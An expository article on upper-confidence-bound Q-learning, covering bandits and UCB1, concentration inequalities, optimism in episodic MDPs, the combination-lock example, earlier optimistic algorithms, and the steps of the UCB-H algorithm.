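# Upper-confidence-bound Q-learning: optimism, finite-sample guarantees and their limits

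## Bandits, Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner takes actions and tries to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The learner does not know the rules of its environment, so it learns by trial and error. The algorithm combines two older ideas. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 Cambridge thesis, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The UCB rule, which comes from the study of slot-machine problems, raises the estimates for rarely tried actions, which encourages the learner to try them. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) combined the two and proved a limit on how much reward the learner forgoes while learning.

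### The multi-armed bandit

A gambler faces $A$ slot machines, or "arms". Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from its own fixed distribution. The gambler doesn't know these distributions and, after each play, sees only the reward of the arm played. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives other examples of the same problem, such as a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts clicks, or a doctor who picks a treatment for each patient in a trial.

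Write $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the average of the best arm. The *regret* after $T$ plays is

$$\mu^* T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm that the gambler chose at play $t$. The formula uses true averages instead of actual payouts, so luck with the machines does not count, only the choice of arm.

Always playing the arm with the best record so far is a bad plan, because one unlucky result can put the gambler off the best arm for good. Playing a random arm some fixed fraction of the time cures that, but the gambler then goes on wasting the same fraction of plays for ever, and regret grows in proportion to $T$. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 that avoids both faults. Play every arm once. After that, always play the arm with the largest index

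$$\hat\mu(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and $t$ is the number of plays so far on all arms together. The square root is the *exploration bonus*.

One of the test cases in that paper has two arms: arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.9 and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise they pay 0. Suppose that the opening play of arm 1 happens to pay nothing and the opening play of arm 2 pays 1. One possible continuation runs like this:

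| Plays so far | Arm 1: average (plays) | Arm 1: index | Arm 2: average (plays) | Arm 2: index | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (1) | 1.18 | 1 (1) | 2.18 | arm 2, pays 1 |
| 3 | 0 (1) | 1.48 | 1 (2) | 2.05 | arm 2, pays 0 |
| 4 | 0 (1) | 1.67 | 0.67 (3) | 1.63 | arm 1, pays 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 (2) | 1.77 | 0.67 (3) | 1.70 | arm 1, pays 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 (3) | 1.76 | 0.67 (3) | 1.76 | a tie |

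The row for four plays is the interesting one. Arm 1 has failed in its only trial, arm 2 has succeeded in two out of three, and UCB1 goes back to arm 1 anyway. No new information about arm 1 has come in. Its bonus has crept up with $\ln t$ while the bonus of arm 2 has shrunk with every play. A gambler who went by averages alone would never have returned, since an arm with one success on its record can never again average 0. (The regret so far is 0.9: three plays of arm 2, at 0.3 each.)

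The argument for why this works is short, and versions of it recur throughout the theory of UCB algorithms. Suppose that every arm's observed average lies within one bonus of its true average. Then every index is at least as large as the true average of its arm, and larger by at most two bonuses. If UCB1 plays arm $a$, the index of $a$ is at least the index of the best arm, which is at least $\mu^*$. So

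$$\Delta(a)=\mu^*-\mu(a)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}.$$

A poor arm can win the comparison only while the gambler has played it just a few times. Rearranging gives $n(a)\le 8\ln t/\Delta(a)^2$. *Optimism* means acting on estimates that are, with high probability, no lower than the true values.

Auer and colleagues turned this into a bound on expected regret:

$$8\sum_{a:\,\Delta(a)>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta(a)}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_a\Delta(a).$$

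For the two arms above and 100,000 plays, the bound is about 308, compared with a loss of 30,000 from playing arm 2 every time. With a gap of 0.1 and only 1,000 plays, the bound is about 553, even though always playing the worse arm would lose only 100. Bounds in this field are often too loose to be useful until the number of plays is large.

Herbert Robbins and Tze Leung Lai had already shown in 1985 that no sensible rule can make regret grow more slowly than logarithmically on a fixed problem. But the bound grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, even though confusing two nearly equal arms loses almost no reward. Slivkins derives a second bound that does not depend on the gaps. By the inequality above, an arm played $n$ times adds at most about $\sqrt{n\log T}$ to the regret. The sum over arms is largest when the plays are evenly spread, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log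 T}$. For comparison, trying every arm equally often at the start and then committing to the apparent winner has a regret guarantee of order $T^{2/3}$, up to factors in $A$ and $\log T$.

In the paper's experiments, Auer and colleagues compared UCB1 with a randomised rule that played a random arm with a probability that shrank like $1/t$. The randomised rule performed best on almost every problem when they tuned it separately for each one, but its performance fell quickly with poor tuning. UCB1 is attractive because it needs no such tuning and no prior knowledge beyond the range of the rewards.

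### Where the bonus comes from

Everything above rests on the assumption that averages stay within their bonuses, and *Hoeffding's inequality* is what justifies it. Take $n$ independent samples that all lie between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1-p$, their average is within

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, while asking for much greater confidence costs little, because $p$ enters only through a logarithm. The UCB1 bonus is this expression with $M=1$ and a failure probability that falls as play goes on: the chance that an average of a given number of samples errs by more than the bonus, in a given direction, is at most $t^{-4}$.

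Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of samples that does not depend on the results, but $n(a)$ depends on the rewards. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) singles this out as the delicate point of the proof. Slivkins gives the example of a rule that plays an arm twice, plays it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never plays it again. If the arm is a fair coin, the final average has expectation 13/24 instead of 1/2, because the rule collects more data only when the first two rewards are both 0.

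Slivkins fixes this by imagining that each arm has a tape with its rewards already written in order, so that the $j$-th play of the arm reads the $j$-th cell. For any fixed $j$, the inequality applies to the first $j$ cells. The *union bound* limits the chance that it fails for at least one $j$ on at least one arm, because the chance that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If the inequality holds for every $j$ and every arm, it holds for however many times the gambler ends up playing each arm.

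### Episodic Markov decision processes

A bandit is the same after every play, but in most decision problems an action also changes the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes this effect. In the episodic version, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, for a total of $T=KH$ steps. At step $h$ it sees which of $S$ states it is in, picks one of $A$ actions, collects a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. The setting is *tabular* when $S$ and $A$ are small enough for the learner to store a number for each combination of state, action and step. A bandit is the special case with $S=H=1$ and random rewards.

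A *policy* $\pi$ specifies an action for every state and step. Its *value* $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode for a learner who starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same, except that the learner takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

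$$Q_h^*(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^*(s')\big],\qquad V_h^*(s)=\max_a Q_h^*(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^*=0$ because nothing follows the last step. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of wherever it leads, assuming good play from there on. Someone who knows $r$ and $P$ can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step.

In a two-step example, the agent chooses left or right at each step. In the start state, left gives a reward of 0.4 and leads to a poor state. Right gives no reward and leads to a rich state with probability 0.7 and to the poor state with probability 0.3. At the second step, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0 in the rich state. In the poor state, left gives 0.2 and right gives 0.1.

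Working backwards gives $V_2^*=1$ in the rich state and $V_2^*=0.2$ in the poor one. So going left at the start is worth $0.4+0.2=0.6$, and going right is worth $0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.2=0.76$. Going right is the best first action even though it gives no immediate reward. This depends on the second action, because a learner who goes right again in the rich state gets 0.06 on average.

Regret carries over from bandits, with episodes in the place of plays and policies in the place of arms:

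$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^*(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\Big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ is the state in which that episode starts. A learner who keeps going left at the start, and plays well afterwards, adds 0.16 per episode. Jin and colleagues let an adversary choose the starting states, so their kind of guarantee cannot lean on a lucky sequence of starts.

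### Q-learning

On his page *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls how the idea came about. He had learned from a 1962 book on dynamic programming (the backward calculation just used) how to solve an MDP whose parameters are all known. He asked what an animal inside the MDP could do if it saw one state at a time and did not know the parameters.

His answer replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with whatever happened this time. The learner keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it changes one entry:

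$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the *target*, a new estimate of the action's value that combines the reward just received with the current estimate of the next state's value. The *learning rate* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the target. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, which keeps totals finite when the process never ends. Fixed-length episodes do not need discounting, so $\gamma=1$. In that setting, the learner keeps a separate table $Q_h$ for each step $h$ and takes the maximum from the table for step $h+1$.

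In the two-step example, suppose the estimate for going right at the start is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the current estimate of the rich state's value is 0.8. If going right leads to the rich state, the estimate for going right rises to $0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.8=0.53$. The learner never stores the 0.7 probability of reaching the rich state. That probability affects the estimate only because about seven in ten moves right reach the rich state and raise the estimate.

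After many updates, an entry is a weighted average of all the targets it has received, plus a remnant of its initial value. The $i$-th target has weight $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_{i+1})(1-\alpha_{i+2})\cdots$, with factors up to the latest update. With $\alpha_t=1/t$ the weights are all equal, so old targets count as much as recent ones even though they were computed from worse estimates of the next state's value.

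On his page *PhD Thesis*, Watkins describes the convergence proof in his 1989 thesis as a sketch that did not establish convergence with probability 1. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed this out. Watkins and Dayan gave the full proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). They showed that, with bounded rewards, the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if, for every state and action, the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The learning rates can sum to infinity only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan say this may be a strong requirement, but note that no method could manage with less in a random environment. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not specify how the learner should make sure it tries every action in every state.

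### Choosing one's own data

How hard learning is depends on where the data come from. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. With a *simulator* (also called a generative model), the learner can sample any state and action. Offline, it has only a fixed set of past records. Online, it has only the data it collects by acting.

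With a simulator there is no exploration problem, and the most efficient known algorithms need only sample every state and action equally often. An online learner can't choose which states to sample and must reach them through its own actions. In the two-step example, it can learn the rich state's reward only by going right at the start, which gives up a certain reward of 0.4 and leads to the rich state only seven times in ten. If its early estimates favour left and it follows them, it will never collect the data that would correct them. In longer episodes, reaching a valuable state may require a series of such choices, and random exploration can then fail badly. In his recollections, Watkins calls reinforcement learning half an algorithm and says "the other half is the control of exploration".

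### Model-free and model-based learning

Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. A *model-based* learner estimates them and then solves the estimated MDP as if it were the true one. This requires much more storage. A table of Q-values has $SAH$ entries, one for each state, action and step, while a table of transition probabilities has $S^2AH$ because it also needs an entry for each possible next state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the Q-table has 200,000 entries and the transition table has 200 million.

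Chen and colleagues follow a convention in the field and define model-free algorithms by their memory use. An algorithm is model-free if it needs substantially less space than the full model would take, however many samples it has seen. If memory could grow without limit as samples accumulated, the distinction between model-free and model-based learning would largely disappear. Watkins and Dayan observed that a Q-learner that stores every past transition and replays them all endlessly reaches the same answer as a model-based learner.

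### Sample complexity and high-probability bounds

Regret counts every poor episode during learning. When only the final policy matters, the natural measure is *sample complexity*, the amount of experience the learner needs before it can output a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Some papers count experience in episodes and others in steps, which differ by a factor of $H$.

A regret bound easily converts to a sample-complexity bound when all episodes start from the same state or the same distribution of states. A policy chosen uniformly at random from the $K$ policies played has expected shortfall $\text{Regret}(K)/K$, so if regret is at most $C\sqrt K$, about $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes bring the expected shortfall down to $\varepsilon$. The converse does not hold, because a learner that experiments for a thousand episodes without trying to collect reward may find an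 excellent policy and still have high regret.

Most results on Q-learning take the form "with probability at least $1-p$, the regret is at most so much". A bound on *expected* regret instead averages over runs, so a few runs may still have very large regret. The proofs need a confidence statement for every state and action at every time, and the union bound over these statements introduces the logarithmic factor $\iota=\log(SAT/p)$. With 10 states, 5 actions, a million steps and $p=0.01$, $\iota$ is about 22. Reducing $p$ to $10^{-6}$ raises it only to about 32. Because such factors grow slowly, authors often omit them and write $\tilde O$ in place of $O$.

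### Bernstein's inequality and martingale differences

In an MDP the quantity to estimate is the value of the next state, which can be anything from 0 to $H$. Hoeffding's inequality then has $M=H$, whether or not the values really vary that much. *Bernstein's inequality* uses the variance $\sigma^2$ as well. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, the error of an average of $n$ samples is at most

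$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(4/p)}{n}}+\frac{2M\ln(4/p)}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1-p$. The range $M$ still appears, but over $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so it soon stops mattering. Take $M=10$, a standard deviation of 1 and $p=0.01$. After 1,000 samples Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.51 and Bernstein's allows 0.15. After 5 samples the order reverses, 7.3 against 9.5, and neither figure is worth much.

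The variance is unknown, but a learner can use the sample variance instead, with slightly larger constants. Auer and colleagues had already tried a similar approach with bandits, using an estimated variance in UCB1's bonus. This version did substantially better than the original in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

Both inequalities, as stated, require independent samples, but an online learner's samples are dependent because its past observations affect where it goes next. The tape trick is one way round this. A more general way is to replace independence with a weaker condition. A sequence of random quantities is a *martingale difference* sequence if each has mean zero given everything that came before. For example, a gambler betting on a fair coin may use all earlier tosses to set each stake, but the expected gain from each bet is still zero.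 The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to sums of such sequences. If no stake exceeds 1, then after 10,000 tosses the gambler is within 326 of even with probability at least 0.99, whatever the betting system. Freedman's inequality similarly extends Bernstein's bound, using the variance of each term given the past.

Q-learning produces terms of this sort. Each time the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the value $V_{h+1}^*$ of the next state can differ from its expectation under $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Given the past, this difference has mean zero, regardless of how the learner reached $s$ or why it chose $a$.

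## What optimism means when actions have later consequences

UCB1 works on a bandit because a poor arm can look attractive only until the gambler has played it often enough. The same reasoning carries over to an MDP. Suppose that two things hold in every episode $k$:

- Every estimate is an upper bound, so $Q_h^k(s,a)\ge Q_h^*(s,a)$ for all steps, states and actions.
- The learner is greedy, so its policy $\pi_k$ always takes an action with the largest estimate.

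Write $V_h^k(s)$ for the largest estimate in state $s$ at step $h$. Then $V_1^k\ge V_1^*$, and therefore

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_1^*(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big]\le\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_1^k(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the learner's overestimation, which is its estimated return minus the average return of its policy. The unknown $V^*$ no longer appears. Jin and colleagues begin their regret proof with this step, and so does *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

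On its own the inequality guarantees very little. A learner that kept every estimate at $H$ for ever would satisfy both conditions and might never improve. The overestimates also have to shrink, and this is where greed helps. Define the one-step error of an estimate as

$$e_h^k(s,a)=Q_h^k(s,a)-r_h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^k(s')\big],$$

which is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the immediate reward plus the learner's own estimate of what follows. A greedy learner has $V_h^k(s_h)=Q_h^k(s_h,a_h)$ at every step, so substituting the definition into itself from step 1 to step $H$ gives

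$$V_1^k(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H e_h^k(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), an MDP proof needs a link of this kind between overall shortfall and local bonuses, in addition to the ingredients of the bandit proof. The expectation is over the states that the learner's own policy visits. An overestimate therefore adds to the shortfall only if it is at a state the policy reaches, where the learner is about to collect data.

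Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way, because a greedy learner stays away from the actions concerned.

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) generalizes this into a theorem for discounted problems. At each moment, a state-action pair is either familiar, meaning the learner's estimates for it are accurate, or unfamiliar. If the learner has a fair chance of soon meeting an unfamiliar pair or changing an estimate, it is learning, which can happen only a limited number of times. Otherwise, its estimates for the near future are about right, and since they are also optimistic, its behaviour is close to optimal.

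The estimates need not always be upper bounds. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) lets some of them fall below the true values and bounds the expected regret this adds by a constant times $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. In terms of total steps $T$, that is $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, the same order as the regret that Jin and colleagues show no algorithm can avoid.

### Uncertainty about later states

A bandit bonus accounts for the noise in an arm's own rewards. In an MDP, an action's value also depends on the values of the states that follow, so it can remain uncertain even when the action's immediate effects are fully known.

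Take the two-step example again, and suppose the learner knows the rewards and transition probabilities for the first step but not the rewards for the second. Its first-step estimates have no statistical error, so a bonus that covered only that error would be zero. If the learner initially values every second-step action at zero, it estimates that left is worth its immediate reward of 0.4 and right is worth 0. It goes left, finds that left is actually worth 0.6, and never tries right.

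If the learner instead values every untried action at the second step at 1, the largest reward one step can give, left looks worth 1.4 and right looks worth 1, so it still begins by going left. After two visits to the poor state, it has tried both actions there, and its estimate of that state's value falls to 0.2. Left now looks worth 0.6 and right 0.76, so the learner goes right. It switches because the Bellman equation carries its optimism about the second step back to its estimates for the first.

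In general an optimistic estimate has the form

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\big(\text{average of }V_{h+1}(s')\text{ over past visits}\big)+b_h(s,a).$$

The bonus $b_h$ has to cover only the error of the averaging at this step, because $V_{h+1}$ already contains the bonuses for later steps. If $V_{h+1}$ is an upper bound and $b_h$ is large enough, then $Q_h$ is an upper bound as well. An untried action keeps its initial value $H$, which no true value can exceed. Nothing follows step $H$, so the argument starts there and runs backwards to step 1. (The formal version for Q-learning must also handle averages of old and new estimates.)

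The bonus can depend on $V_{h+1}$, for instance through its estimated variance. Raising the value of the worst next state then brings the next states' values closer together, which lowers the variance and shrinks the bonus. In principle, the bonus could shrink by more than the expected next value rises, so a more optimistic estimate at step $h+1$ would lower the estimate at step $h$. *Closing the Log Gap* rules this out for its own bonus by proving that the bonus changes by at most $1/(16H)$ of the rise in the expected next value.

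### The combination lock

Jin and colleagues use an example called a *combination lock* to show how badly Q-learning can do without optimism. They trace the example back at least to *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993).

Every episode starts in a state $s^*$. For the first $H/2$ steps, action $a^*$ keeps the learner in $s^*$, and any other action moves it to one of the remaining states, from which it can't return before the episode ends. In the second half, the state doesn't change, and the learner earns a reward of 1 each time it takes $a^*$ in $s^*$. All other rewards are 0. The best policy takes $a^*$ at every step and earns $H/2$.

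If ordinary Q-learning starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random, every update replaces 0 with 0 until it opens the lock, because every reward and next-state estimate is 0. The estimates are no higher after three correct actions than after two, so the learner has to pick all $H/2$ correct actions by chance in one episode, which happens with probability $A^{-H/2}$. With $A=4$ and $H=20$ this is $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million, and each failed episode adds 10 to the regret.

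One lucky episode is not enough, because Q-learning passes information back only one step per visit. The first success can change only the entries for step 11 and later, so the choices in steps 1 to 10 remain as random as before. On average, it takes about another million episodes before the learner can begin to improve the entry for step 10.

The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the learner takes a random action with small probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. This doesn't help here, because the greedy actions are already random. If the learner instead breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and that action is wrong, ε-greedy is much worse than choosing every action at random. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, such a learner takes $a^*$ with probability 0.025 at each step and opens the lock about once in $10^{16}$ episodes.

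A UCB1 bonus in every state also fails if it is local, meaning that it affects the choice of action but never enters the targets. When all averages are 0, the index depends only on the visit counts, so the learner takes the four actions in turn. It is still in $s^*$ at step 2 in one episode in 4, at step 3 in one in 16, and at step 11 in about one in a million.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) discusses the index policies of Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis, which have this weakness because they apply confidence bounds only in the current state. Their regret is logarithmic in the long run, but the analysis assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, and the bound hides a term that is exponential in the number of states.

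With optimistic values, the learner opens the lock quickly. This takes only a few lines to prove in the smallest version, which has just one state besides $s^*$, so nothing is random. Every entry for step $h$ starts at $H-h+1$, the largest total reward possible from the remaining steps, and each update replaces an entry with its target (a learning rate of 1 and no bonus). These entries never fall below the true values.

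During an episode, the entry for step $h$ falls by $Q_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. The learner is greedy, so $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ equals $Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})$, and the two cancel when the falls are added over all steps. The table's total fall is therefore $V_1(s_1)$ minus the reward collected, which is at least the regret of the episode.

With $A=4$ and $H=20$, the table's entries initially sum to $2\times4\times(20+19+\dots+1)=1{,}680$, and no entry can go below zero. So the regret cannot exceed 1,680, however long the learner plays. Each failure to open the lock adds 10 to the regret, so the learner can fail at most 168 times, compared with about a million for random guessing.

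In the table, wrong actions have high estimates at first because they lead to a state with high estimates. The learner goes there, earns no reward, and lowers the estimates, starting with the last steps. As the reductions spread to earlier steps, the estimates of the wrong actions in $s^*$ fall one after another, while $a^*$ keeps its high estimate as long as it leads to something the learner hasn't tried.

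Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge takes exponential time to find a goal, even in deterministic problems. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that a small change to the initial values or to the representation of the task makes it tractable. Their change of representation is a penalty for every action, which works for the same reason as high initial values do. When every action is penalised, all true values are negative, so a table of zeros is optimistic.

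### What optimism is not

High initial values were enough for the deterministic lock, but not when outcomes are random. Suppose the arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 starts with an estimate of 1, and the first play fails. If the first update has a learning rate of 1, the estimate drops to 0, and a greedy gambler won't play that arm again as long as another has a higher estimate. With a smaller learning rate, the initial value would influence the estimate for longer, but that influence would fade at a rate that doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate still is.

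UCB Q-learning has a learning rate of 1 at the first visit, so the first update erases the initial value $H$, and optimism then depends on the bonus. An anonymous conference reviewer of Jin and colleagues' paper called the method "a variant of optimistic initialization + tuned learning rates", which understates the importance of the bonus.

Curiosity rewards also encourage a learner to go somewhere new, and *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) lists Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity-driven exploration of 1991 among the earlier uses of an optimistic bias. But an optimism bonus is meant to cover the possible error in a value. It shrinks as that error shrinks, and it can't make an action attractive if even the best case is too poor. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, and an action is known to give no immediate reward and leave two steps remaining. The action is worth at most 2, so a learner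 with an alternative worth 2.5 can ignore it, however unfamiliar the states it leads to. A reward for novelty would send the learner there anyway, and a reward for surprise would never run out at a source of pure noise.

*Posterior sampling* is more similar to optimism. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible problems, updates it on the data, draws one problem at random and acts as if that problem were the true one. Some draws overestimate the optimal value and others underestimate it, so regret in a given episode may well exceed overestimation. The method still works because, given the data, the drawn problem and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The resulting guarantees are often averages over the prior, whereas the optimism argument applies to each problem separately.

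The difference affected who could claim to be first. The same reviewer pointed out that a related method with randomised value estimates, RLSVI, already had a $\sqrt T$ bound, and that it counted as model-free by the paper's own definition. That bound was on Bayesian expected regret, however, and RLSVI needed far more computation and memory. (Measured comparisons of the two approaches come later.)

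Ordinary Q-learning also overestimates, for a less useful reason. Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The largest of the four is $+1$ unless all of them are $-1$, so its average is 0.875. Q-learning puts this maximum into its targets, and the error spreads to earlier steps.

The upward errors in the targets are not optimism, because each individual estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the estimate for the best action is too low, the learner neglects that action. The upward errors also don't help where the learner has no data. On the lock, a table of zeros contains no noise, and its maximum is 0.

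### Interval estimation to delayed Q-learning

Researchers used optimism in reinforcement learning well before anyone could justify it. In Leslie Kaelbling's *interval estimation*, from the early 1990s, the learner counts successes and trials for each action, computes an upper confidence bound on the success probability, and takes the action with the highest bound. In a 1996 survey that Kaelbling co-wrote, the section on the method, *Interval-based Techniques*, appears under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques". Strehl and Littman (2008) later analysed an extension to MDPs in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*.

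Brafman and Tennenholtz formally justified optimism in 2002 with R-MAX. The learner keeps a model of the MDP in which any action it has not tried often enough in a given state leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action often enough in a state, it replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies and computes a new policy. Each policy either does nearly as well as the best one or has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar state-action pair, and there are finitely many of these. The learner therefore never has to choose explicitly between exploring and exploiting, unlike E³, an earlier algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh that also has a polynomial guarantee.

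R-MAX treats an action as either known or unknown, whereas UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, works with degrees of uncertainty. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Its regret is at most $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/p)}$ with probability $1-p$, where $D$ is the *diameter*, the expected time to travel between the two states furthest apart, using the best policy for the trip.

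*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that choosing the most favourable model can be rewritten as adding a bonus in the backward recursion for values, so the two designs are more alike than they appear.

UCBVI, a model-based algorithm that Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Ian Osband and Rémi Munos published in 2017, adds its bonus directly to the Q-values. Jin and colleagues credit this change with removing the extra factors of $\sqrt S$ and $\sqrt H$ in earlier bounds. They give UCBVI's regret as $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^2SAT})$ in their setting and UCRL2's as at least $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^2AT})$. Another of their reviewers objected to comparing episodic with non-episodic algorithms in this way, and UCRL2 does solve a harder problem because it has no resets.

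The model-free precursor is *delayed Q-learning*. Strehl and Li (2006), with three co-authors, introduced it in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for discounted problems. It works as follows:

1. Every estimate starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value, and the learner always acts greedily.
2. The learner collects $m$ targets for a state-action pair before it considers changing the estimate.
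3. It then computes the average of the $m$ targets plus a fixed bonus $\varepsilon_1$. If this is lower than the old estimate by at least $\varepsilon_1$, it becomes the new estimate. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. If an attempt fails and no estimate anywhere has changed since the learner began collecting those targets, the learner stops collecting for that pair until some other estimate changes.

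Averaging over $m$ targets keeps the noise below $\varepsilon_1$ with high probability, and the bonus offsets the remaining noise, so the estimates stay optimistic. The estimates never increase, and each successful update lowers one by at least $\varepsilon_1$, so each state-action pair has at most $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon_1)$ successful updates. This is the same counting argument as in the deterministic lock, with batches added to handle the randomness.

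With 10 states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon_1=0.1$ and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula in the paper gives batches of $m\approx79{,}000$ visits. Changing one entry once takes a full batch, and each entry may need up to 100 changes.

Strehl and Li proved that Delayed Q-learning acts within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on all but $\tilde O\big(SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)\big)$ steps. This was the first proof that a learner can explore efficiently without storing a model. For R-MAX, which does store a model, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of $\tilde O\big(S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)\big)$. The bound for Delayed Q-learning is smaller by a factor of $S$ but larger by a factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the two bounds are equal at 1,000 states, ignoring constants and logarithms.

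To compare this with regret bounds, Jin and colleagues imagine a learner that takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy and then follows it for the rest of the $T$ steps. This requires starting states to be drawn from a fixed distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. Ignoring factors of $S$, $A$ and $H$, the regret is about $1/\varepsilon^4+\varepsilon T$. The two terms balance at $\varepsilon=T^{-1/5}$, giving regret of order $T^{4/5}$. Over a million steps, $T^{4/5}$ is about 63,000, while $\sqrt T$, the rate that model-based algorithms had already reached, is 1,000.

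## The algorithm, its learning rate and its exploration bonus

UCB-H, the simpler of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes an estimate after every step, whereas Delayed Q-learning collects a batch of targets before it changes one. The H stands for Hoeffding, whose inequality sets the size of the bonus.

### The steps

1. Before the first episode, set every estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ and every state value $V_h(s)$ to $H$, and every visit count $N_h(s,a)$ to 0. The value after the last step, $V_{H+1}$, is always 0.
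2. At step $h$, in state $s_h$, take the action $a_h$ with the largest $Q_h(s_h,a)$.
3. Collect the reward $r_h$, observe the next state $s_{h+1}$, and add 1 to $N_h(s_h,a_h)$. Call the new count $t$.
4. Compute the bonus $b_t=c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$, where $c$ is a constant.
5. With the learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$, move the estimate towards the target $y=r_h+b_t+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$:
$$Q_h(s_h,a_h)\leftarrow\alpha_t\,y+(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s_h,a_h).$$
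6. Set $V_h(s_h)$ to $\min\{H,\max_a Q_h(s_h,a)\}$, and go on to the next step.

Line 5 is the ordinary Q-learning update, except for the bonus in the target and the unusual learning rate.

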